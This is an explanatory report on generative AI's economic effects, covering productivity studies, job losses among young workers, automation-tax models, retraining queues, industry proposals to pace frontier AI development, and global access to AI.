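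*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) summarizes the two best-known experiments. In one, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) gave writing tasks to 453 college-educated professionals. Access to ChatGPT reduced the time they took by 40 percent and raised the assessed quality of their work by 18 percent. At that speed, someone could finish two thirds more in an hour. People who had done worse at first benefited more, so the gap between participants narrowed. The experiment measured performance on set tasks, so it doesn't show whether employers would turn the time saved into higher pay, shorter hours or fewer staff.

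Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at one firm. An AI assistant raised the number of problems they resolved per hour by 15 percent on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved most. The most skilled became only slightly faster, and some of their work became slightly worse. Agents and customers both gained something, since fewer agents quit and their interactions with customers improved. The firm got more work from each paid hour, but the results don't show how much of that gain went into pay.

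More recent evidence also supports gains on tasks, though less clearly. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, calls the effect on workers' productivity mixed but generally positive. The 2026 survey figures also imply a sizeable gain. If workers spend 5.3 percent of their hours using AI and save 2.1 percent, the same work would otherwise have taken 7.4 percent, so AI cut the time by about 28 percent. These are workers' own estimates, and people may misjudge how long a task would have taken without AI. If the estimates are roughly right, AI has had little effect on total output mainly because people use it for so little of the day, rather than because it doesn't help much with the work they use it for.

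Both experiments tested assistants, whereas newer agents can carry out long tasks on their own. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by Federal Reserve Board economists, cites evidence that new models complete longer and longer software tasks. It adds that such test results are hard to translate into productivity at work. Assistants help new recruits do the job almost as well as experienced colleagues, but agents could reverse this benefit to beginners by making it unnecessary to hire them.

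Freelancing shows how productivity gains can go to the customer. Hui, Reshef and Zhou, cited by Marciniak, found that freelancers in the occupations most exposed to AI got less work and earned less after ChatGPT and image generators appeared, even if they had strong records. Their clients presumably got text and pictures for less money or did the work themselves. But clients still paid people for tasks that AI could do, according to a 2026 study by OpenAI and the freelance platform Upwork, cited by Esposito and Zhang. Projects related to AI had larger budgets than comparable work, but they took more hours and the hourly rate was no higher.

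### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) provides the most prominent evidence that people are losing jobs because of AI. The paper uses monthly records through September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. After the spread of generative AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to it fell by 16 percent relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The fall was concentrated in occupations where AI tends to replace work rather than assist with it. Pay changed much less than employment.

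A relative fall of 16 percent can occur even when fewer than 16 percent of jobs disappear. Suppose a company employs 100 young programmers and 100 young nurses. If it cuts the programmers to 92 and raises the nurses to 110, programming employment has fallen by 16 percent relative to nursing, with a loss of only eight jobs. The comparison accounts for anything that affects a whole company, such as a bad year for sales. It can't rule out a shock that hits one occupation everywhere, such as employers having hired too many programmers during the pandemic. The result holds when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it.

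Later data mostly show a wider gap. Esposito and Zhang report that Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, repeated the analysis with online career profiles. By August 2026, it estimated the shortfall at 20 percent for the youngest workers in the most exposed occupations and 7 percent for workers of all ages. Employment in AI-related roles had grown by 19 percent since November 2022, compared with 3 percent for all other roles. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) now track employment by age and exposure to AI in a dashboard run with ADP.

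New graduates may also be losing pay. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares graduates by college major. Those from the majors most exposed to AI had initial declines of 5 percentage points in employment and 13 percent in earnings, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. This may explain why pay seems stable in the ADP data. A computer science graduate who takes a shop job isn't counted in the average pay of programmers, but their lower earnings still count in a study that follows graduates.

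Many researchers think it is too early to blame AI. A Brookings review of recent studies describes the evidence as inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups as "premature". Highfill and Samuels (2026) even associate AI with a shift towards younger and relatively less educated workers in US industry accounts, though their results weaken when they change their assumption about when AI became widespread.

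Firms report almost no effect of AI on how many people they employ. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) cites a Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26 that asked firms how AI had changed their total employment over the previous six months. Of the firms, 2.3 percent said it had increased, 2.0 percent said it had decreased, and 95.7 percent said it had not changed. The answers were nearly the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI. But a manager who doesn't replace a junior who leaves may not attribute this to AI, and total employment can stay the same while the age mix of workers changes. Bonney and colleagues find that firms using AI in more parts of the business were more likely to report job cuts. After accounting for how widely firms used AI, they found no clear link between cuts and AI that only helped workers with individual tasks.

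Researchers also disagree about which occupations count as exposed. Some, including Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), estimate exposure from records of what people ask chatbots. Bick and colleagues think these measures are probably inaccurate, because the software that sorts the conversations usually doesn't know the user's occupation. It classifies more than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations as editing documents, a task officially listed for occupations that employ only 2.4 percent of workers. A lawyer editing a contract may therefore count as an editor. Errors like this tend to make exposed and unexposed workers look more alike, so a study that uses such a measure could find no effect even if there is one.

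If AI caused the losses in the ADP data, young applicants have borne them, while experienced workers have kept their jobs without an obvious rise in pay. Employers may have saved on wages, but payroll data can't show whether they kept the savings as profit or lowered their prices.

### Two findings from Denmark

Researchers can use Danish records to link AI use to individual workers and their wages. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found no effect on earnings or recorded hours two years after adoption. Their estimates rule out effects larger than 2 percent, according to Esposito and Zhang's summary. So if AI had made these workers more productive, very little of the gain had reached their pay.

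*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a study for Denmark's central bank, found a clearer effect on firms. It compared firms that first used AI in 2023 with firms that did not use it, measuring each firm's employment against its own earlier trend. By late 2025 the firms with AI had fallen 11 percent further below trend than those without, up from 6 percent after two years. All of the gap came from firms with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time employees. These firms hired fewer people rather than dismissing staff, and employment in occupations exposed to AI fell 25 percent below trend, compared with 7 percent in others. Wages did not change.

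The two results can both be right, because workers who already have jobs can keep the same pay and hours while small firms hire fewer newcomers. Bonin and colleagues also had more recent data. One weakness of their comparison is that a firm that adopted AI during a growth spurt might have slowed down anyway. Revelio's American data suggest that firms with AI are growing faster than others, but that may be because fast-growing firms are more likely to adopt it.

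The effect is still too small to show up in total Danish employment. Industries exposed to AI have lost jobs, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of the loss to AI adoption. The people most likely to have lost out are those who would otherwise have been hired, although some may have found work at other firms. The study measured jobs and wages but not profits or prices, so it does not show whether owners or customers gained.

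### Why job losses can appear before job creation

Esposito and Zhang argue that payroll statistics would show job losses first even if AI eventually created as much work as it removed. An established software company already has customers sending support requests, and it needs fewer staff hours to answer them once its AI is good enough. An entrepreneur can use the same AI to write a new program, but must still test it, win approvals and find buyers before hiring anyone. Until then, payroll statistics don't count the entrepreneur's own unpaid work.

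Their model gives a sense of the delay. If AI leads people to start ΔE extra projects a year, and a fraction ν of unfinished projects reaches the market each year, then soon after the change the number of extra products on sale is approximately

**extra products = ½ × ν × ΔE × t²**

where *t* is the number of years since the change. The square means that products come slowly at first and then faster. Suppose people start 1,000 extra projects a year and a fifth of the unfinished ones reach the market annually. Following the process exactly, with no project abandoned or closed, about 6 new products are on sale after three months, 94 after one year and 740 after three. The saving in support hours arrives as soon as the existing company installs the AI.

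Paid hours will recover fully only if new paid work equals the hours that AI saves. That work can come from existing firms selling more, from maintaining new products or from founders hiring developers. Even then, a support worker who loses a job in the first year may not be hired by a new company in the fourth.

There are early signs that AI is helping people start businesses. Esposito and Zhang cite one study that found more than 10 percent growth in new firm formation in industries where AI can help most with starting a company, and another that found about 20 percent more startups in industries exposed to AI. In the second study, employment and wages in those industries also grew, which would be a gain for workers. But the new firms were smaller than usual, and a new business may never employ anyone except its founder.

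Neither the losses nor the new jobs are yet visible in industry-wide payrolls. Esposito and Zhang compared 72 American industries up to early 2026. From the end of 2022, workplaces that already existed when ChatGPT appeared lost jobs equal to 13.6 percent of 2019 employment. They lost jobs no faster than in the years before, and new workplaces more than replaced those jobs. The loss was 1.1 percentage points larger in industries one standard deviation more exposed to AI than average, but with a standard error of 1.9 points, that difference is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

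The argument explains how early job losses could be temporary, but it is hard to test. Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that a slow spread of AI and no effect at all would so far look the same in payroll totals. Their model predicts that differences should appear first among new recruits in exposed jobs, which fits the ADP evidence. But the model doesn't guarantee that the new jobs will come, and their evidence from the computer age shows the early losses more clearly than the later recovery.

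### Larger firms and their shareholders

The largest measurable gains so far have gone to shareholders, through higher share prices. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, calculates that seven companies account for about two fifths of the increase in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's launch. The seven companies' value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half. But share prices depend on expected profits, so shareholders could lose much of this wealth if those profits never arrive.

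AI favoured large firms even before chatbots became common. Marciniak cites Babina and colleagues (2024), who found that American firms that invested more in AI had faster growth in sales, employment and market value. These gains went mainly to larger firms, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated. Workers may have benefited from the hiring. Customers could gain from the firms' new products but lose if weaker competition later raised prices.

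Furman estimates that building data centres had raised American GDP by only about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026. Spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which doesn't count towards GDP. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) supports this for the third quarter, when AI imports subtracted about as much from GDP growth as AI investment added.

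The boom in share prices has mattered more because shareholders spend more as their wealth rises. Including it, Furman estimates that the total effect is to raise GDP by 0.6 percent and lower unemployment by 0.3 percentage points, or about half a million people in a labour force of roughly 170 million. Some workers therefore gained jobs from the spending, even if others lost theirs to AI. These estimates come from simulations with one of the Federal Reserve's economic models, and Furman warns that other methods might give different results. In the same model, the gains reverse if the construction and share price booms end.

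Some customers have paid more. Carollo and colleagues find that demand from data centres has raised the price of memory chips and other inputs. Software has also become more expensive, perhaps partly because it now includes AI features. These increases pushed up overall inflation. Customers also benefit from free services such as chatbots, but GDP largely leaves out their value, as the research organization RAND points out. Nobody can simply subtract the higher prices from those benefits to tell whether households are better off overall.

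### Productivity and workers' share of income

American productivity growth has picked up, but AI probably didn't start it. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG) finds that growth rose from 1.5 to 2.2 percent a year and thinks AI may be starting to contribute. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports a more confident view, that growth doubled in 2025 as the economy reached the rising part of the productivity J-curve. But CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the apparent technology boom disappears after adjusting for hours worked or for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment. Carollo and colleagues attribute most of the pickup to factors that predate generative AI, and Furman calls the signs of an AI effect "debatable and not large".

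The time that workers say they save gives a rough upper limit on the productivity gain. If the whole 2.1 percent became extra output, productivity would be about 2 percent higher than without generative AI. That is slightly more than half a percentage point a year over the nearly four years since ChatGPT appeared, not far below the acceleration EIG describes. But *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that nine in ten reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years, although 69 percent of their firms used AI. Some workers may be keeping the saved time for themselves, a benefit that would not show up in wages or output.

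It is too early to say whether AI has shifted income from workers to owners. The labour share of income in the United States reached a record low before the AI boom, so its low level now is not evidence that AI lowered it. Even a large rise in share prices doesn't lower the labour share, because capital gains are not part of national income. AI would lower it only if output rose faster than total pay, and few firms have yet noticed any extra output.

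Executives expect that to change over the next three years. Those surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues predict that AI will raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent, while cutting employment by 0.7 percent. On those figures, about half of the productivity gain would come from employing fewer people. Employees, by contrast, expect AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5 percent.

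## Would slowing AI spread its gains more widely?

Slowing the adoption of AI could leave displaced workers better off at a small cost to everyone else, judging by economists' models of earlier automation. The case for slowing its development is weaker, because slower improvement also leaves smaller gains to share. In 2026 many people at AI companies called for slower development, mainly for safety. The waiting periods they have proposed so far would last weeks or months, whereas displaced workers take years to move into other jobs.

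### Displaced workers who cannot borrow

Beraja and Zorzi (2024) argue in *Inefficient Automation* that firms automate too quickly because they ignore how hard it is for displaced workers to borrow. Someone who loses work to a machine typically earns less for several years, then recovers part of the loss in another occupation. Borrowing against that later income would help them get through the bad years, but lenders advance little to people between jobs, and few workers own shares they could sell.

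For example, suppose that automating an office this year lowers a clerk's income by $10,000 now and raises it by $10,500 a year later. At a market interest rate of 4 percent, the later sum is worth about $10,100 today, so the change looks like a small gain. But a clerk who has used up their savings and is behind on the rent might need $12,000 next year to make up for losing $10,000 now, so the change would leave them worse off. Firms don't account for this difference when they decide how fast to automate, because they discount their own profits at the market rate.

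This argument is about waste rather than fairness. In Beraja and Zorzi's calculations, a temporary tax on automation raises total welfare even though the government has no wish to redistribute income. The argument would no longer hold if workers could borrow freely, or if the government could pay them enough to tide them over.

Beraja and Zorzi fitted a larger model to American occupations since 1980, when 56 percent of workers did routine jobs. In the model, the best tax on investment in automation starts at about 5 percent, rises to about 7 percent over a decade and fades to roughly zero by year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years instead of 16 to get halfway to its final level. The table shows the tax's effect on each group as an equivalent permanent change in consumption.

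| Group | Effect of the tax on welfare |
|---|---|
| Workers in automated occupations | +0.80% |
| Workers in other occupations | −0.19% |
| New generations of workers | −0.08% |
| Overall | +0.20% |

New generations lose slightly because the tax lowers the value of companies and the dividends they pay. The tax spreads the gains more evenly, leaving workers in automated occupations 0.60 percent worse off than other workers instead of 1.58 percent. But the overall gain is small, and it stays between 0.19 and 0.29 percent when Beraja and Zorzi change their assumptions about savings, job mobility and how fast machines wear out.

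Direct payments could help workers in automated occupations as much as the tax would. The average worker would need about $19,000, or roughly $1.1 trillion in all. By comparison, Congress budgeted $551 million in 2022 for Trade Adjustment Assistance, which supports Americans who lose their jobs to imports. Beraja and Zorzi conclude that the benefits of slower automation could be costly to replicate. However, most of the $1.1 trillion would be transferred between people, so it isn't comparable to lost output. The case for slowing automation depends partly on a judgement that governments won't raise that much money for displaced workers.

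### Why a tax helps when slower progress does not

Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, start from fairness instead. Workers in their model are all alike until a technology arrives that can do some of their jobs, after which an extra dollar is worth more to the people whose pay has fallen. For the equipment and software that replaced American routine jobs, they calculate that the best tax would have been 7.5 to 10 percent between 1985 and 1995 and would then have declined. Without the tax, automation raised the welfare of unaffected workers by 8 percent and lowered that of displaced workers by 1 to 3 percent. With the tax, displaced workers would have gained up to 1 percent, and the other workers' gain would have been 1 to 2 percentage points smaller.

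The main part of their formula for the tax rate multiplies three things:

**(displaced workers' total wages ÷ spending on machines) × (extra value of a dollar to them) × (percentage fall in their wages when machine use rises by 1 percent)**

The full formula adds a matching term for everyone else. Suppose displaced workers earn as much in total as firms spend on the machines, a dollar is worth 20 percent more to them than to the average person, and 1 percent more machines lowers their wages by 0.4 percent. The tax is then 1 × 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 percent. Twenty years later, half of these workers may have moved on while firms spend twice as much on machines. The ratio of the workers' earnings to machine spending would then be a quarter, and the tax would fall to 2 percent because it raises pay for fewer of the people it was meant to help.

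Lehr and Restrepo found that inventing machines more slowly does not have the same effect as taxing them. When they modeled the technology advancing 50 percent more slowly with no tax, welfare fell by 0.42 percent.

Suppose a machine does a task for $90, so a worker who competes with it can charge no more than $90. A 5 percent tax raises the machine's price to $94.50. With slower progress, the price might also have been $94.50, but because the machine used more electricity, materials and engineers' time. Suppose also that at the higher price, customers buy 96 machine-made tasks instead of 100.

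| | No intervention | 5% tax | Slower progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a machine-made task | $90 | $94.50 | $94.50 |
| Most a competing worker can charge | $90 | $94.50 | $94.50 |
| Machine-made tasks sold | 100 | 96 | 96 |
| Tax revenue | $0 | $432 | $0 |
| Net loss on machine-made tasks | $0 | $9 | $441 |

Workers get the same protection either way. With the tax, customers pay $432 more for the 96 tasks, but the government can hand that money back. The only loss is on the four tasks that customers no longer buy. Each was worth between $90 and $94.50 to them and would have cost $90 to produce, so the total loss is about $9. With slower progress, the $432 is lost too. Doubling the tax would roughly quadruple the $9 loss, which is why economists tend to favour a modest tax and distrust a large one.

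The tax slows the adoption of machines but not their development. Beraja and Zorzi also study slower adoption, since the government in their model taxes firms' investment in machines while the machines keep getting cheaper on the same schedule. The two papers therefore don't conflict. Both support a temporary tax, and Lehr and Restrepo add that slower invention is a poor substitute for one. They find that faster progress always raises welfare when the best tax is in place, because a government can slow the adoption of a cheap machine by taxing it, and keep the revenue.

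A tax can also slow the move to new jobs that it is meant to ease, because higher pay in the old jobs gives people less reason to leave. When Lehr and Restrepo account for this, the best tax fades sooner, and in some versions it has become a subsidy by 2020.

### How long displaced workers take to move

Lehr and Restrepo estimate that workers in exposed routine jobs moved to unexposed ones at a rate of 2.7 percent a year. At that rate, of 1,000 such workers, fewer than seven would leave in 90 days, 973 would remain after one year, and about 760 would remain after ten. These figures exclude newcomers, who replace about 2 percent of workers a year. If all newcomers start in unexposed jobs, exposed jobs would employ a little over 60 percent as many workers after ten years as at the start.

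The 2.7 percent rate is inferred from pay records rather than a count of people changing jobs. Americans who held routine jobs in 1985 suffered about 70 percent of the later fall in those jobs' relative pay, which implies few of them left in time. Lehr and Restrepo find similarly slow movement among American workers facing competition from Chinese imports (1.8 percent a year) and among Colombian workers after the country's 1990 tariff cuts (3 percent). Beraja and Zorzi use a much higher rate, 10 percent, but it covers every change of occupation, including moves into exposed work.

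If workers can save, the best policy in Lehr and Restrepo's model holds back all automation for four to five years, so that workers can build up savings and start moving to other work before their pay falls. The delay helps because workers know the fall is coming. Lancashire's handloom weavers had much more time, yet their number kept growing for years while their pay collapsed.

### A queue for retraining

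In Lehr and Restrepo's main calculations, each displaced worker has the same chance of moving however many others are trying to. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, drops that assumption in a model of AI adoption. Displaced workers compete for a limited supply of instructors, training places and credentials, so a sudden wave of displacement creates a queue. With *U* people in the queue and a maximum of *Z* completions a year, the number who return to work each year is

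**completions = Z × (1 − e^(−1.26 × U/Z))**

The 1.26 comes from American training records and implies an average wait of nine to ten months when there is no queue. Levy Yeyati's reference case sets *Z* at 2.625 percent of the workforce. For a country with 100 million workers, that gives the following results, excluding people who give up.

| People in the queue | Completions a year | Average wait if the queue stays that long |
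|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 million | 1.0 years |
| 5 million | 2.4 million | 2.1 years |
| 10 million | 2.6 million | 3.8 years |

Levy Yeyati compares two paths that both end with AI doing 35 percent of the tasks that people do at the start. Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final level on the slower path and 4.4 years on the faster one. In a country of 100 million workers, about 2.6 million people lose their work each year at the peak of the slower transition, and almost 9 million at the peak of the faster one. Some displaced workers leave the labour force, for example by claiming disability benefits or retiring early. Their share is 8 percent on the slower path and 26 percent on the faster one.

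The faster path also brings the benefits of AI sooner. For it to be worthwhile, full adoption would have to raise labour productivity by a further 7.2 percent, assuming that people who leave the labour force value each year out of it at 58 percent of the earnings they lose. If only market output counts, the gain would have to be 12 percent. Levy Yeyati takes three illustrative gains of 1.4, 4.1 and 9.4 percent from other researchers' work. Only the largest exceeds 7.2 percent, and none reaches 12 percent.

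This seems to contradict Lehr and Restrepo, because Levy Yeyati's slower path involves no tax revenue and delays the productivity gain itself. Much of the difference comes from the queue. He estimates that one more displacement at the peak of the slower path costs other people in the queue a total of 1.29 years of average earnings, none of which the firm responsible pays. Five years later, the cost is 0.46 years. Lehr and Restrepo's model doesn't include this cost, so slowing progress can't reduce it. They also say that slower progress could in theory raise or lower welfare, and that their negative result applies to the cases they calibrated.

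Nobody knows the economy's capacity to retrain people, so Levy Yeyati tried several values. Doubling the capacity lowers the 7.2 percent threshold to 3.4 percent, which suggests that a country could expand retraining instead of slowing adoption. But the extra places help only if the courses lead to jobs, and Beraja and Zorzi note that such programmes often have mixed results. Halving the capacity makes both paths much worse, with 24 percent of displaced workers leaving the labour force on the slower path and 45 percent on the faster one.

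The productivity estimates may also be too low for the AI of the next few years. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI adds about 32 percent to output by 2030, far above either threshold. But AI that powerful would probably take over more than 35 percent of tasks, and the threshold rises with that share, from 3.8 percent if AI eventually does 25 percent of tasks to 9.9 percent if it does 45 percent. Levy Yeyati also gives displaced workers' losses no more weight than anyone else's gains. A government that wanted to spread the gains would require a higher return before choosing the faster path.

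### How well the models fit AI

In 2023 Beraja thought the case for slowing automation was weaker for language models than for earlier technologies. The argument about borrowing is weaker if AI mainly displaces well-paid office workers who have savings. It also applies only to technology that takes over people's work. Beraja and Zorzi count "certain types of artificial intelligence" as such technology, along with industrial robots and automated cashiers. But they acknowledge that some automation makes workers in the same occupation more productive.

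The evidence on young workers complicates the comparison. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, every new worker starts in an unexposed job, so the economy adjusts most easily as new generations enter the workforce. In the American payroll data, AI seems to have hurt newcomers most. Many recent graduates have little savings and no salary yet that they could borrow against. They resemble the people who cannot borrow in Beraja and Zorzi's model, except that they are just starting their careers. If AI removes entry-level jobs in many occupations at once, choosing a different career at 22 protects people less than it does in these models.

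Beraja and Zorzi also found that slowing automation brings larger gains when the pay gap opens faster. They matched their model to a gap that took about fifteen years to reach half its final size, and Korinek expects AI to move much faster. In a statement that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) published in July, he said that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers, while AI "may give us only a few years." Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2020), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, find that a tax on robots is best while the current generation of routine workers is still working and should end once they retire. If AI transformed office work in five years, most of the people affected would still be decades from retirement, so retirement would help very little.

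*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (April 2026) supports a calmer view. Its researchers asked experienced workers to judge AI's output on thousands of realistic text-based tasks. They found that AI improves steadily across a wide range of work, like a rising tide, rather than suddenly mastering one job after another. They conclude that governments still have time to build institutions that could respond, although few kinds of text-based work will escape the pressure entirely. Their projections assume that AI keeps improving at its recent pace, which they regard as a fast scenario. Progress could be faster still if AI begins to do most AI research itself.

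All these models also assume that displaced workers can find other work. Korinek and Donghyun Suh drop this assumption in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), where AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do every task a person can. In their model, machines take over steadily more complex tasks. If enough harder tasks always remain, wages can rise forever. If human abilities have a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier, when automation displaces workers faster than the economy builds the capital to employ them, which is close to Allen's explanation of Engels' pause. Slower automation would reduce this early fall by giving the economy time to build that capital. But if machines can eventually do every task, slowing down only postpones the collapse, and people then need an income from something other than work.

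### Changing the direction of AI instead of its speed

Some economists would rather change what AI does than how quickly it arrives. In *Steering Technological Progress*, slides for an early draft of their work, Korinek and Stiglitz (2022) contrast two advances in transport. Google Maps makes human drivers more productive, while Waymo's cars replace them.

In the final version of *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) find that steering innovation in this way does the most good where the safety net works badly, because better jobs can reach people whom benefits don't. Steering becomes more valuable at first as technology reduces the value of labour, but beyond a certain point its value declines and redistribution becomes the better policy. Preserving demand for human work does little good if machines can do nearly all of it for less. At that stage, they expect steering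 to aim more at people's well-being than at their productivity.

*Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) gives three reasons why companies might not choose pro-worker AI on their own: misaligned incentives for firms and developers, a tendency for research to continue in the direction it has already taken, and a pro-automation ideology among developers. Its proposed remedies include changes to the tax code, investment in AI for health care and education, and legal protection for the expertise that workers supply. None of these requires slowing AI development, and workers would benefit earlier if pro-worker products arrived earlier.

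EIG's *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer*, by contrast, describes steering as extremely difficult and risky, and notes that officials who review grant applications don't ask how a new technology will affect the demand for labour. Even Google Maps is a less clear example than it looks, because it makes a taxi driver's knowledge of the streets less valuable. But EIG also cites research showing that displacement can do lasting harm. AT&T's mechanical switch replaced telephone operators from the 1930s onward, and many of these women lost their jobs and were less likely to be working years later.

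### What the pacing proposals would do

The best-known call for slower AI in 2026 came from inside the industry. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for slowing progress. The signatories want the option of a slowdown but don't ask for one yet. They fear that AI capable of automating AI research could improve faster than people can understand or control it. They would use a slowdown to address emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. The statement doesn't mention wages or jobs.

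*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further in November and proposed legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the proposal's five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in its own AI research.

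Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the stated reasons, which are to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Anthropic separately supports managing the pace of displacement, but the delay is primarily about safety.

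Some forecasters have estimated how much delay these measures would cause. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to artificial superintelligence (ASI) using a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A company that has to wait can continue its research with its previous model, which is only slightly worse, so even repeated waits cause little delay. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports the group's own estimate for the training delay. The table compares these estimates with Lehr and Restrepo's rate of 2.7 percent a year.

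| Measure | Estimated delay to very advanced AI | Exposed workers who move in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2–3 days | about 0.02% |
| 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted | 37 days | 0.3% |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | 0.9% |
| The extra time Amodei hoped for in September | 1–2 years | 2.7–5.3% |

Even the longest of these delays gives few people time to change jobs. By comparison, the tax in Beraja and Zorzi's model adds six years to the time automation takes to get halfway. Unlike the tax, a waiting period restricts only what an AI company does with a new model in its own laboratory. It doesn't stop the company from selling the model, or an insurer from using last year's model to process claims. Since American workers spend only about 5 percent of their work hours using AI, adoption could continue for years even if nobody trained another model.

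Some critics want a much longer delay, which would be closer to the timescale of the economic models. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe requires many years of slower progress, and would pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States negotiates with China. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that the industry needs to stop rather than slow down a little, like a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. At Lehr and Restrepo's rate, a ten-year slowdown could let about a quarter of exposed workers move, in addition to those who retire. But it would do so by slowing invention, which lowered welfare in their calculations, so it would have to be justified on safety grounds.

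### Lost benefits, rivals and enforcement

The economic cost of a short delay is modest. If AI would eventually raise output by 10 percent, delaying the whole process by a year costs about 10 percent of one year's output, spread over the transition. A delay of 126 days costs about 3.5 percent, and less if firms are still adopting older AI models. Lost medical advances are harder to count. Someone who dies before a cure arrives cannot make up the loss later, and the economic models omit this because they measure welfare by consumption or earnings. Slower development of frontier AI could delay new drugs as well as the automation of clerical work, while a tax on automating particular jobs would have little effect on medical research.

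Competition makes it hard for one company to slow down. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), industry leaders increasingly agree that a slowdown may be necessary, but no laboratory can risk acting alone. Two equally advanced companies might both prefer that both slow down. But if only one does, the other can take its customers, so each keeps going whatever it expects its rival to do. Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

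A binding rule would solve that problem, and its details would affect who gains. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities." If it were law, it would mainly restrict the leading company and give others time to catch up, which could help pass the gains to customers through lower prices. Audits and resident evaluators might have the opposite effect, since a small company has fewer sales to pay for them.

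A rule in one country does not bind companies elsewhere. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If only American companies observed a 60-day wait, the 126-day delay that Gould and Bostock estimate would use up roughly one third to two thirds of that lead. Amodei rejects a full pause partly for this reason. Falling behind would also make the gains harder to share, because a government can more easily tax the profits of AI companies in its own country. Lifland instead concludes from the short American lead that only an international agreement could provide enough time.

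Limits on releasing a model are easier to enforce than limits on using it inside the company. The US government has already held back products. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but not when its researchers start using it, so a waiting period for internal use depends on evaluators inside the company. An agreement between countries would need something similar, and *Pacing the Frontier* says the tools for this don't exist yet. One of its signatories warns in a comment that "a bad implementation can make things worse."

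Slowing adoption has better support in the models, but a tax on automation has to distinguish machines that replace workers from machines that help them. That is fairly easy for an automated checkout but harder for an AI subscription, which one law firm may use to take on more clients and another to manage with fewer paralegals. Beraja and Zorzi suggest alternatives, such as reducing subsidies for investment in automation, as South Korea did, or making firms pay severance or higher payroll taxes when they automate and lay people off. But the small Danish firms that adopted AI mostly hired fewer people rather than dismissing staff, so a charge on layoffs would miss much of what AI seems to have done so far.

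## Who can use advanced AI, and what would widen access?

Nearly one in five working-age people in the world used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026. Many of the others lack, for example, an internet connection, a suitable phone or an assistant that works well in their language. Free chatbots and falling prices have made AI much cheaper, but they don't remove those obstacles. Public loans brought electricity to most American farms within about twenty years, so governments can close this kind of gap. Whether a connection then raises incomes depends on what people can do with it.

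### From a power socket to a frontier model

To use advanced AI, a person needs electricity, an internet connection, a device, a free account or the money for a subscription, and enough skill to get useful answers in a language the AI handles well. The company that owns the model also has to be willing to serve them. Anyone who wants to build AI products or do AI research also needs computing power.

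Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gives figures for some of these layers in the Global North (rich industrial countries) and the Global South (developing countries). In the table, the first two columns of figures are shares of the population, except for AI use, which is a share of the working-age population. The last two columns, calculated from the first two, show the share of people with one layer who also have the next.

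| Layer | North | South | North, of those with the layer above | South, of those with the layer above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% | – | – |
| Internet | 90.1% | 65.7% | 92% | 74% |
| Basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% | 78% | 73% |
| Use of generative AI | 27.5% | 15.4% | 39% | 32% |

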